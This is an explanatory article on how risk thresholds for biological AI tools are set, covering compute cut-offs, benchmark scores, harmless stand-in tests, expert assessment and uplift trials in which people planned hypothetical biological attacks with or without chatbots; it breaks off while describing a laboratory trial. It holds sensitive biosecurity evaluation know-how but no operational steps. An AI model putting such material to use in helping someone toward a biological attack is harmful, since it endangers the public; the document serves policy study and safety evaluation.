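# Setting risk thresholds for biological AI tools: measurement and expert consensus

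## What a risk threshold for a biological AI tool is

A biological AI tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Scientists use these tools in medicine, agriculture and basic research. Some of the abilities that make the tools useful could also help someone cause serious harm, so companies and governments have begun to set risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the point past which a tool needs extra review or safeguards, or should not be released. Companies and governments can set a threshold by measurement, by asking specialists where it should lie, or by both.

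### What the tools do

Many of the best-known tools work on proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the tasks in a living cell. A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of units, and two people behind it shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) reports that scientists now have access to about a million computed structures, in addition to the roughly 230,000 that laboratories determined over 40 years. Other tools work in the opposite direction, proposing a molecule to do what the user specifies. Rivera says this has already sped up research on antibodies and antivenoms. The output is a design on a computer, which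 a laboratory must still make and test.

A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or an agent built on one, meaning software that uses the model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It can help with biology and many other subjects. A handful of rich companies build the leading chatbots. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* reports that the leading biological tools, by contrast, are relatively cheap to develop, come from developers in many institutions and countries, and can nearly all be downloaded and modified by anyone. It is much harder to establish a norm among scattered academic laboratories than among a few companies.

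The two classes may also be dangerous in different ways. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models mainly lower barriers. By explaining, instructing and troubleshooting, they make existing knowledge accessible to more people, and so may increase the number able to cause harm. Design tools mostly help people who are already skilled, and may raise what Sandbrink calls the ceiling, the worst harm that anyone could cause. Together, the two could raise the ceiling and bring it within reach of many more people. Sandbrink reached this view by studying historical weapons programmes and reasoning about what the software might add to them. The analysis is sensible but includes no measurements, and Sandbrink described the risks from design tools as less defined than those from language models.

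Anyone writing a threshold has to decide which of these dangers it is for. If the worry is lower barriers, the natural measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. If the worry is a higher ceiling, a trial with beginners could miss the danger entirely, because experts gain the most.

The distinction has also blurred since 2023. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested seven language-model agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with biological AI tools. This falls short of skilled design work, which Lee and colleagues say now needs its own tests, but it suggests that a beginner could use a general-purpose model to operate a specialist's tool. The Frontier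 Model Forum, the industry body for the largest AI developers, similarly warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a combination of agent and tool may have abilities that evaluating either alone would not reveal. A threshold based only on the tool can therefore be out of date as soon as a better agent appears.

### From risk to a cut-off

Strictly, a risk threshold is a level of expected harm, or a probability of harm, above which a developer or government will not accept a model without further measures. Older industries have had such limits for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several of them. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member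 of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Nobody can measure a number like that directly in an AI model, so people who work on AI use substitutes. A capability threshold is a described ability of a model that triggers review or safeguards because it is thought to bring the risk near the risk threshold. A proxy is anything easier to measure than risk that is used in its place, such as a test score or the amount of computing used in training. A cut-off is the exact value of a measure at which a consequence follows.

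An invented example shows how they connect. Suppose a government sets a risk threshold by refusing to accept any tool that raises the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic by more than one in 10,000. Analysts judge that a tool would add that much risk if it let people with a general science degree finish design work that now takes a specialist. That ability is the capability threshold. To find out whether a new tool provides it, the developer gives a group of graduates some harmless design problems and uses the share they solve with the tool as a proxy. If the share reaches the cut-off of 60 percent, the tool goes to outside review. This process can fail if the harmless problems are a poor guide to the ability, or if the ability matters more or less to the real risk than the analysts supposed.

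Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want companies to build this chain starting with the risk. A company, or preferably a regulator, first states how much risk is too much. Analysts then make a risk model, which maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level helps set the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions.

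In 2024 Koessler and colleagues argued for starting with risk because a capability threshold chosen on its own can be set in the wrong place without anyone noticing. An alarming ability may do little damage if attackers cannot access the model or if defences are good. They thought companies were mostly asking whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paying little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Risks from different hazards can also be measured in the same units, such as expected deaths, so a company can check whether its threshold for biology is about as demanding as its threshold for hacking. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company with a finished product to decide that whatever risk the product carries is acceptable.

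Koessler and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that estimates of these risks are still highly unreliable and a company with a release at stake has a reason to prefer a low one. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that expert judgement and principles of safe design should count as well. A sceptic might reply that an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is also too unreliable to set the capability threshold that decides releases. That seems half right, since the estimates are just as uncertain when used to set capability thresholds, but people can argue about them at that stage before anyone has a model to sell.

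Biological AI tools pose a further difficulty because the scheme assumes that testing for an ability is the easy part. Rivera finds that few suitable tests exist. The common scores measure how well a tool's rankings agree with laboratory results, which is hard to translate into a statement about risk. Halstead adds that the testing can itself be hazardous. Testing a chatbot mostly involves checking whether it gives laypeople information that experts already have, whereas testing a design tool might produce dangerous information that nobody had before.

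### What to measure, and where to draw the line

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a RAND report's lead author as saying in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Checking this claim requires knowing which abilities the speaker had in mind and how much of each would count as too much. Every threshold involves choosing what to measure and where on that measure to draw the line, and good data on what is measured does not settle where the line should be.

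Deaths are among the easiest things for a regulator to count, but regulators still disagree enormously about how many to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different industries and countries set for an accident killing 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranged from one in a million per year down to one in 100 billion. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels differ by that full range, a factor of 100,000. Measurement seems unlikely to account for a gap that large. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, that some had looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits.

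*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in AI, where the company Anthropic ran trials to measure uplift on a biological task. One model raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. The samples were small and came without confidence intervals, so the difference may be noise. Even a flawless trial would not have shown why the threshold should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, because someone chose that number rather than measured it.

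The words "empirical" and "consensus" can mislead when people apply them to a whole threshold, because they often describe different parts of it. In an empirical method, the cut-off comes from observed data, such as test results or trials. In an expert-consensus method, a panel of specialists agrees on the cut-off, sometimes through a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. A panel might agree on which abilities are worrying but leave the cut-off to be worked out from how human specialists score on the same test. Or a laboratory might make a careful measurement and then ask a panel what level is too high. RAND's 2026 risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design may need cut-offs of one kind or the other before regulators can use it, and the choice is still open.

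### Why no cut-off can be checked against outcomes

In many fields, incident records eventually reveal a badly placed threshold. Cybercrime records, for example, are extensive. The FBI's complaint centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. An analyst who misjudges how often attacks succeed can use such data to correct the estimate.

Anterola and colleagues break the risk into the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that follows a success. Observed events give some basis for estimating all three for cybercrime, but not for sophisticated biological attacks, because the base rate of successful ones is "effectively zero in the modern era". Experts can still give estimates, and a well-run exercise can help them be more careful and more honest about the range, but it cannot test those estimates against real attacks.

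A long period without an epidemic is also weak evidence that a cut-off is well set. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that if AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. If the probability stayed constant, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be about 98.5 percent at the lower rate and about 90 percent at the higher one, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish the two rates. Ruling out the higher rate by the usual 5 percent standard would take roughly 300 years without such an epidemic. Because models change within months, a cut-off that is far too lax and one that is far too strict would probably both be replaced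 before any epidemic occurred.

The lack of attacks to study is a welcome gap in the evidence, but there is a second gap that researchers could fill. The American National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of biological AI tools, since most earlier assessments had looked at chatbots. More studies could better measure what the tools let people do, but deciding where to set a threshold would still take judgement.

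### Who sets thresholds, and what crossing one triggers

AI developers set many of the thresholds now in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's own account of a shared threshold for biology. According to the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, crossing a threshold leads to a closer inspection and in some cases stronger safeguards, and the result feeds into decisions about further development and release. Companies do not usually abandon a model because it crosses a threshold. Some developers have also applied the safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, which is known as precautionary activation.

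Governments have also set thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which both laws define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government when the compute used to train a model passed a set amount, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Rivera agrees with Koessler and colleagues that training compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would still use it as a first filter, because a false alarm would then lead only to some paperwork and further scrutiny for the developer. A threshold that can delay a release needs better evidence.

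Research funders matter more for biological AI tools than for chatbots because many of the tools come from university groups that depend on grants. Funders can act before anyone has built the model. Rivera proposes that the US government require a review before it funds any project likely to produce a capability of concern, and another before the finished model's release. At the time, federal policy on dangerous biological research offered only voluntary guidance for in silico research, which is done entirely by computation.

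## Training compute and test scores as measured cut-offs

The best-known numerical threshold for biological AI tools was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under a White House executive order on AI from October 2023, companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

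Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about ten years to reach the biological line and about 10,000 years to reach the general one. Developers reach these lines in weeks or months by running hundreds or thousands of chips at once.

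### What the 2023 order required

A company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such testing, the company had to include any results it had on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to acquire. The rule did not forbid training or releasing a model.

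The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, with 10²⁶ and 10²³ as provisional thresholds until then. Section 4.2, where both numbers appear, does not explain how they were chosen. A developer can count operations fairly precisely, but the 10²³ cut-off was not based on observations of biological models becoming dangerous at that level. The Trump administration rescinded the order in 2025. People still argue about its biological threshold because it is the clearest attempt so far to define numerically which of these tools deserve attention.

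### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler give a full defence of compute thresholds for general-purpose models. Such models tend to make fewer prediction errors when trained with more compute, and those that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. It is hard to evade the threshold by using less compute, since the resulting model will generally be less capable. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

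Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They want it used only as a first filter, with slower, better tests used to decide what safeguards a model needs, and they thought the 2023 order mostly worked this way. Missing a risky model is more serious than flagging a safe one, because nobody runs the slower tests on a model the filter misses.

Heim and Koessler were much less sure about biology. They argued that whether a compute threshold makes sense in a specialised field depends on whether scaling laws hold there and how many developers would exceed it. They found little research on scaling in biological tools and thought that other factors, such as data quality, mattered much more than in general-purpose models. Biological tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a great many groups could reach a low threshold.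 They thought a threshold might suit large language models trained on biological sequences, though the evidence there was also thin.

### Which tools fell above the line

Rivera argues against the biological line by comparing two protein tools. The order would have covered AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures and took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train, 38 percent over the line. It would not have covered RFdiffusion, which proposes proteins that do not exist in nature and took 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations, about 470 times below the line. Yet Rivera regards designing new proteins as a powerful new capability that could have more potential to create hazards than predicting the shapes of proteins.

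AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, would also have fallen below the threshold. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, put its training compute at about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an early 2024 review of nearly a hundred models, found one well over the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It is a protein language model, which learns patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text.

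| Model | Training operations | Position against the 10²³ line | Equivalent time on one A100 at full speed | Source of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times above | about 60 years | Epoch AI |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10²³ | 1.4 times above | about 14 years | Rivera |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 33 times below | about 16 weeks | Smith and colleagues |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | 470 times below | about 8 days | Rivera |

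AlphaFold 3's place in the table is less certain than it looks. The lower line applied only to models trained mainly on sequence data, and AlphaFold 3 also learned from protein structures. Halstead listed three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10²³ operations (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica), and did not include AlphaFold 3. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, so a margin of 38 percent might disappear under a different method. RFdiffusion is so far below the line that it would stay below under any method.

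The word "primarily" left another gap. As Epoch AI explained, a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens, the small chunks into which training data is divided. That data could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases, and they would still make up a minority of it. Such a model would have used 100 times as much compute as the biological threshold but only a tenth of the general one, so its developer would not have to report it. Galactica, a language model with some biological sequences in its training data, was probably a real example of this gap. A regulator could close it by counting how much biological data a model was trained on, regardless of its share of the total.

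Redrafting the threshold would not help with the small tools. To catch RFdiffusion, it would have to be set below about eight days' work for a single A100 at its rated speed. Real training runs are slower than that, but the threshold would still cover almost anyone with one good chip and a month to run it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that universities produce the vast majority of the publicly documented ones. A threshold that low would therefore send the government many reports from academic laboratories, nearly all about harmless work, and would give up the advantage that Heim and Koessler saw in leaving small developers alone. In any case, the 2023 reporting rule for models was addressed to companies.

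About one in five biological tools in the same survey were adapted from an existing model by further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. This extra training usually takes little compute, yet it can give a model an ability the original lacked. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the large initial training run, partly because later adaptations are so numerous and are often done by other developers. That is sensible for chatbots, but for biological tools it may leave out the training that produces the abilities that matter for risk.

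Some proposals keep a compute threshold but add other triggers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended scrutiny for models above the order's compute threshold, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models whose developers claim a capability of concern. The data trigger would cover small models trained on dangerous data that is hard to obtain. A small design tool trained on public data would face scrutiny only if its developer chose to describe the capability of concern.

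### Does more compute make a better biological model?

Much of the evidence on this comes from ProteinGym, a public set of tests that Notin, Kollasch and colleagues introduced in *ProteinGym* (2023). It gathers experiments in which scientists made many slightly altered versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that it contains 217 standardised experiments covering millions of altered sequences. A model scores the same versions, and the test checks whether the model ranks them in the same order as the laboratory results.

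The usual measure of how closely a model's ranking matches the laboratory's is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks. If a model ranking five versions swaps the top two and the bottom two but ranks the middle one correctly, four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0. Σd² is then 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

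Larger models do not reliably score higher on this test. Rivera reports that of 72 models with published ProteinGym results, the tenth best was GEMME, a lightweight model with a few easily understood parameters, which beat some much larger protein language models. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' performance on this kind of task declines beyond a certain size. A protein language model estimates how probable a sequence is, and biologists use that probability as a guide to how well the protein works. Hou and colleagues showed that a model's size, its training data and chance can all make the probability diverge from the protein's real fitness. A bigger model may therefore get better at estimating probability without getting better at predicting fitness.

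Some evidence does link scale to higher scores. *ProtLingo* (2026) compared several models under the same conditions and found that the larger ones generally scored highest, although a compact model did better for its size. Epoch AI had earlier noted that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed smaller models on most benchmark tasks. More data also seems to help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found that predictions of protein function improved overall, with some setbacks and no sign of levelling off.

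These results are compatible if compute improves performance within some families of models and over some range of sizes, but is a poor guide for comparing tools that do different jobs. Epoch AI judged that progress in biological models depends more on data availability and quality than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. This judgement deserves some weight because Epoch AI spends much of its time tracking compute, but its survey had compute estimates for only a small subset of the models.

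Training compute has also grown unevenly. In early 2024, Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the biological threshold and estimated that training compute had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that pace, most of those models would have had successors above the threshold within about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov later examined more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that compute had grown fast between 2017 and 2021 but slowed notably afterward. A government that set its threshold by projecting the earlier trend would have expected far more reports than it was likely to get.

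### Why a good test score is not a risk level

If training compute is too indirect a measure of a tool's ability, an alternative is to set the cut-off on a test of that ability. ProteinGym is the most obvious test to use, but it lacks much of what such a cut-off would need.

Rank correlation depends only on order, so in the example with five versions, the score would be 0.8 whether all of them worked better than the natural protein or all of them barely worked. The overall score is also an average over very different experiments. Alex Carlin objects to treating ProteinGym as a single benchmark because some of its experiments measure how tightly molecules bind, others how fast a reaction runs and others how quickly cells grow. Two tools with the same average could be good at different things, only one of which would worry a biosecurity specialist.

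The score also involves no user, so it does not measure whether a person could do anything new with the tool, or how far that person would have got with older software. A regulator who wanted a cut-off at 0.6, for example, would need evidence that people can finish some worrying kind of work with tools that score above 0.6 but not with tools that score below it. Rivera therefore wants tests closer to the uplift trials that developers run on chatbots.

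GEMME's tenth place, Rivera's own example, is good evidence that compute does not predict ProteinGym scores. It does not show that GEMME is riskier than the larger models it beat, because by Rivera's account the scores are hard to connect to risk. GEMME predicts the effects of mutations, whereas some of the larger models can also generate sequences or serve as the base for other tools. A supporter of compute thresholds could argue that compute tracks this broader usefulness, which ProteinGym does not measure. The comparison with RFdiffusion is a stronger argument than GEMME's rank because it concerns what the tools can do and does not depend on a leaderboard.

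Some researchers saw the lack of good measurements as a reason to delay regulation. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that biological models should not be regulated until people better understand what they can do. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) drew nearly the opposite conclusion and urged governments to decide faster which risks matter most and what adequate testing would involve. Waiting for better measurements is reasonable only if someone is making them, and academic developers have little reason to pay for security tests that no funder or regulator has asked for.

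### Testing on harmless stand-ins

*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article in *Science*, proposed a way to test for dangerous abilities without producing anything dangerous. Governments would work with specialists to design tests for advanced biological models before release. According to TIME, where a test would be too risky, the developer would give the model a benign task as a substitute. Officials would use the results to decide whether and how much to restrict access.

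A model's score on a harmless stand-in task indicates its ability at the real task only if the model is about as good at both. Rivera describes how the developers of the open version of ESM3, a protein language model, left certain sequences out of its training data, including proteins unique to viruses. Its general performance barely changed, but it became markedly worse at predictions about viral proteins, so a test on ordinary proteins would have overstated what it could do with viral ones. Understating a model's ability is the more worrying error. A model trained on unusual and sensitive data might look mediocre on an ordinary stand-in and do much better on the real task.

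At least one group has tried the method in a laboratory. In earlier work, done only on computers, AI tools had redesigned proteins of concern, but it was unclear whether the new versions would function. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, published by NIST. They had the tools redesign safe stand-in proteins and tested the results. The new versions had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that the tools of the time could not yet do this kind of redesign reliably.

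This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to set cut-offs from computer scores alone. The designs' predicted structures closely matched the original, so a cut-off based on that match would have rated the tools as more capable than they were. That error would make a threshold too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient, but other computed scores may not err in the same direction.

Ikonomova and colleagues also concluded that such testing takes significant time, technical skill and money. They offer their framework and test proteins as a general benchmark, which should spare others part of the work. But laboratory testing of all the thousand or more models in Epoch AI's survey is unrealistic, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

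### The case for expert assessment first

In 2024, Smith and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, addressed that choice while advising the UK government on biological tools. The government's AI Safety Institute was already testing leading general-purpose models before release. Smith and colleagues recommended that specialists first assess biological tools by reading the scientific literature and consulting developers and other experts, and that the government decide on testing afterwards, rather than simply extending the institute's approach to these tools.

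They doubted that anyone could build suitable tests for the whole field. Chatbots all take questions in plain language, so one set of questions can test many models. Biological tools differ in their inputs and outputs, and often need a trained specialist to run them. A test for software that designs proteins, for example, is useless for software that assembles genomes from fragments.

Testing only the riskiest tools would save work, but Smith and colleagues thought those tools were hard to identify. For chatbots, an institute can start with the few companies that train the largest models. Biological tools have no such short list of developers, and AlphaFold 2's modest training compute shows that size is a poor guide to which tools are riskiest. Specialists also did not understand well enough how different kinds of tool might contribute to harm, or which sorts of attacker they might help,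 so testers would have to guess which abilities to measure.

Smith and colleagues, like Halstead, worried that tests could be hazardous. Their reason was that even writing a realistic test can mean spelling out a dangerous task. They thought a test's added danger and expense were unlikely to be justified where the literature and expert opinion already gave enough information for a decision.

They did include a role for measurement. If an assessment identified a high-risk group of tools and the literature could not settle how capable they were, testers could examine a few of them by hand. The results would guide the design of automated tests that developers could repeat on later models. Experts would decide which tools to measure, and the results would go back to them. CLTR and RAND Europe later assessed the field along these lines in their Global Risk Index.

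Halstead backed literature-based assessment for similar reasons, adding that governments should keep the results private because even a review of published work could draw attention to dangerous information. But the method Halstead describes assesses tools that developers have already released. Anyone can download most of the leading ones, so a worrying finding comes too late to limit access to them and can only inform decisions about later tools. A threshold that controls release needs evidence about a model before the public has it, and a new kind of tool may have no literature to review.

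### What newer tests have done to that case

Language-model agents have weakened the objection that the tools are too varied to test. An agent accepts instructions in plain language whatever tool it is operating, so testers can use one format for a range of tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well large language models use protein design tools, and RAND's earlier test of seven agents both rely on this. ABLE's results suggest that leading models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding the relevant information, identifying a suitable tool and running it. Both tests measure how well an agent uses a tool, so a developer would need a different test to find out the most that an expert could achieve with the tool itself.

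The benchmark's developers withheld sensitive details, including how they scored the tasks, to limit the hazard. This precaution and the NIST study's use of harmless proteins suggest that careful groups can test some relevant abilities without publishing instructions for causing harm. But secrecy makes a score harder to use as a cut-off, because outside specialists cannot judge whether 70 percent is alarming without knowing what earned the points. A regulator could give a few vetted reviewers full access, though everyone else would have to trust them.

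The difficulty of covering the field has eased much less. Epoch AI found that developers reported risk-related evaluations for only about 28 of the 1,196 models in its survey (2.3 percent). Frontier language models made up 68 percent of that group, which leaves about nine others. Cost probably doesn't fully explain this, because documented risk assessments should be cheaper but were nearly as rare, at 2.5 percent. Epoch AI used language models to gather most of these data, so the exact counts may be off, but probably not by enough to change the overall finding.

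Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, argues for more measurement while accepting much of what CLTR said about the dangers. A catalogue can record a model's size, whether anyone can download it and what safeguards its developer reports, but these details do not show what the model enables people to do. Aharony warns that if nobody measures that directly, governments may fall back on size, openness and developers' claims. The objection applies to both compute thresholds and expert assessment, since a panel reading the literature is limited to the evidence it contains.

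Support for direct testing has grown, at least in published reports. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. Aharony reports that two organisations, NTI | bio and Concordia AI, have started a working group on how to conduct such evaluations. Aharony is unsure how much work is needed: a single experiment might show that the gap is not real, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or it might take a new subfield.

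## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do, whereas tests such as ProteinGym measure what a model can do by itself. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, set both the same task and compare the results. Most of these trials have tested general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence about biological AI tools.

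### How a trial works

Researchers first choose whose abilities to measure, since a model that greatly helps a beginner may add little for a professional. They then assign people to groups at random, to keep the most motivated or experienced from all ending up in the same group. The control group normally gets the internet without AI, because an attacker would have that anyway. A trial with no control group is hard to interpret. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to look for dangerous information. The students found some, but nobody measured how much they would have found with a search engine.

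Specialists mark the work, ideally without knowing who had access to the model, and the researchers check whether the gap between the groups is statistically significant. The usual standard is that a gap at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the model made no difference. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the gap, so researchers can detect a trivial benefit if the trial is very large and can miss a large benefit if it has too few participants. A useful cut-off therefore also specifies how large the gap must be, and researchers set it before they see the results.

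In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for material uplift in a trial of an unreleased model at Amazon. They recruited 527 non-experts, roughly 140 of them for the part on biology. Some participants used the model to plan a hypothetical attack, and others used only a search engine. A third group used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. The model would count as giving material uplift if it raised any one measure of plan quality by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10), in both new and revised plans. No measure in biology met the threshold, though the model met it in one of the three other fields.

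Because they compared many measures, Gupta and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent. This makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss. That strictness suits a drug trial, where the company has to prove the effect it hopes to find, but in a safety trial the company hopes to find no effect, and a stricter threshold makes that result more likely.

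Gupta and colleagues also used judgement to set some of the trial's thresholds. After discussions with specialists, they chose a secondary cut-off of 10 percent for the share of the model's instruction that experts rated as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The result for biology was 19 percent. The model's instruction was apparently good by this measure, but it did not make the participants' plans much better.

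### The early trials

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), tested chatbots from the summer of 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. In its main comparison, 12 teams of three people spent up to 80 hours each planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Gupta and colleagues quote a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly two trials out of three.

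A comparison of 12 teams could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI ran a bigger trial of GPT-4 at about the same time, with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 students, and also found no significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues reviewed both trials, along with the 2023 student exercise and an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the sample size. They concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk.

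Peppin and colleagues had several complaints about the research itself. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies. All four covered only information and planning, which are early steps in the long series leading to harm. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole series, and to concentrate on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models.

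Those criticisms hold up better today than the reassuring conclusions. A non-significant result from a few dozen people is weak evidence of safety, and the models tested are now about three years old. Later trials are larger and use better methods, but most still test chatbots.

### A cut-off of 2

Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just under Anthropic's cut-off of 2. Claude Opus 4 had earlier reached 1.82, and testers judged a later model slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

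A small trial provides little evidence about whether the true ratio is 1.97 or 2. Suppose ten people with a model average 59.1 points out of 100 and ten people without it average 30. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, is 15 points in each group. The ratio of the averages is 1.97, and its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. Because the whole interval lies above 1, the trial is good evidence that the model helps, but it doesn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2. To bring the top of the interval under 2 with the same averages, the researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group.

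A developer therefore needs a rule for cases where the interval includes the threshold, as well as the threshold itself. The invented model passes if the rule is to fail a model only when its whole interval is above 2, but fails if the rule is to pass a model only when its whole interval is below 2. The first rule rewards a company for running a small trial, because a wide interval will almost always extend below 2. The second gives the company a reason to pay for a large trial, since only a large trial can clear a model whose true ratio is, for example, 1.7. Outsiders cannot apply either rule if the company publishes a ratio without an interval.

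The ratio also depends on how well people do without AI. If the control group averages more than 50 points out of 100, no model can double its score. But if only one person in a hundred succeeds without AI, a model reaches a ratio of 2 by helping one more succeed. The same model can also have different ratios on different tasks. Gupta and colleagues list 2.53 for Opus 4 from another Anthropic trial, above the 1.82. A cut-off of 2 is therefore meaningful only for a particular task, type of participant and marking method.

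### From written plans to laboratory work

In most trials, researchers grade written plans or answers, but a beginner may still fail to carry out a good plan. Earlier trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran a much larger one. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

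*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 participants access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks stood in for a longer procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses.

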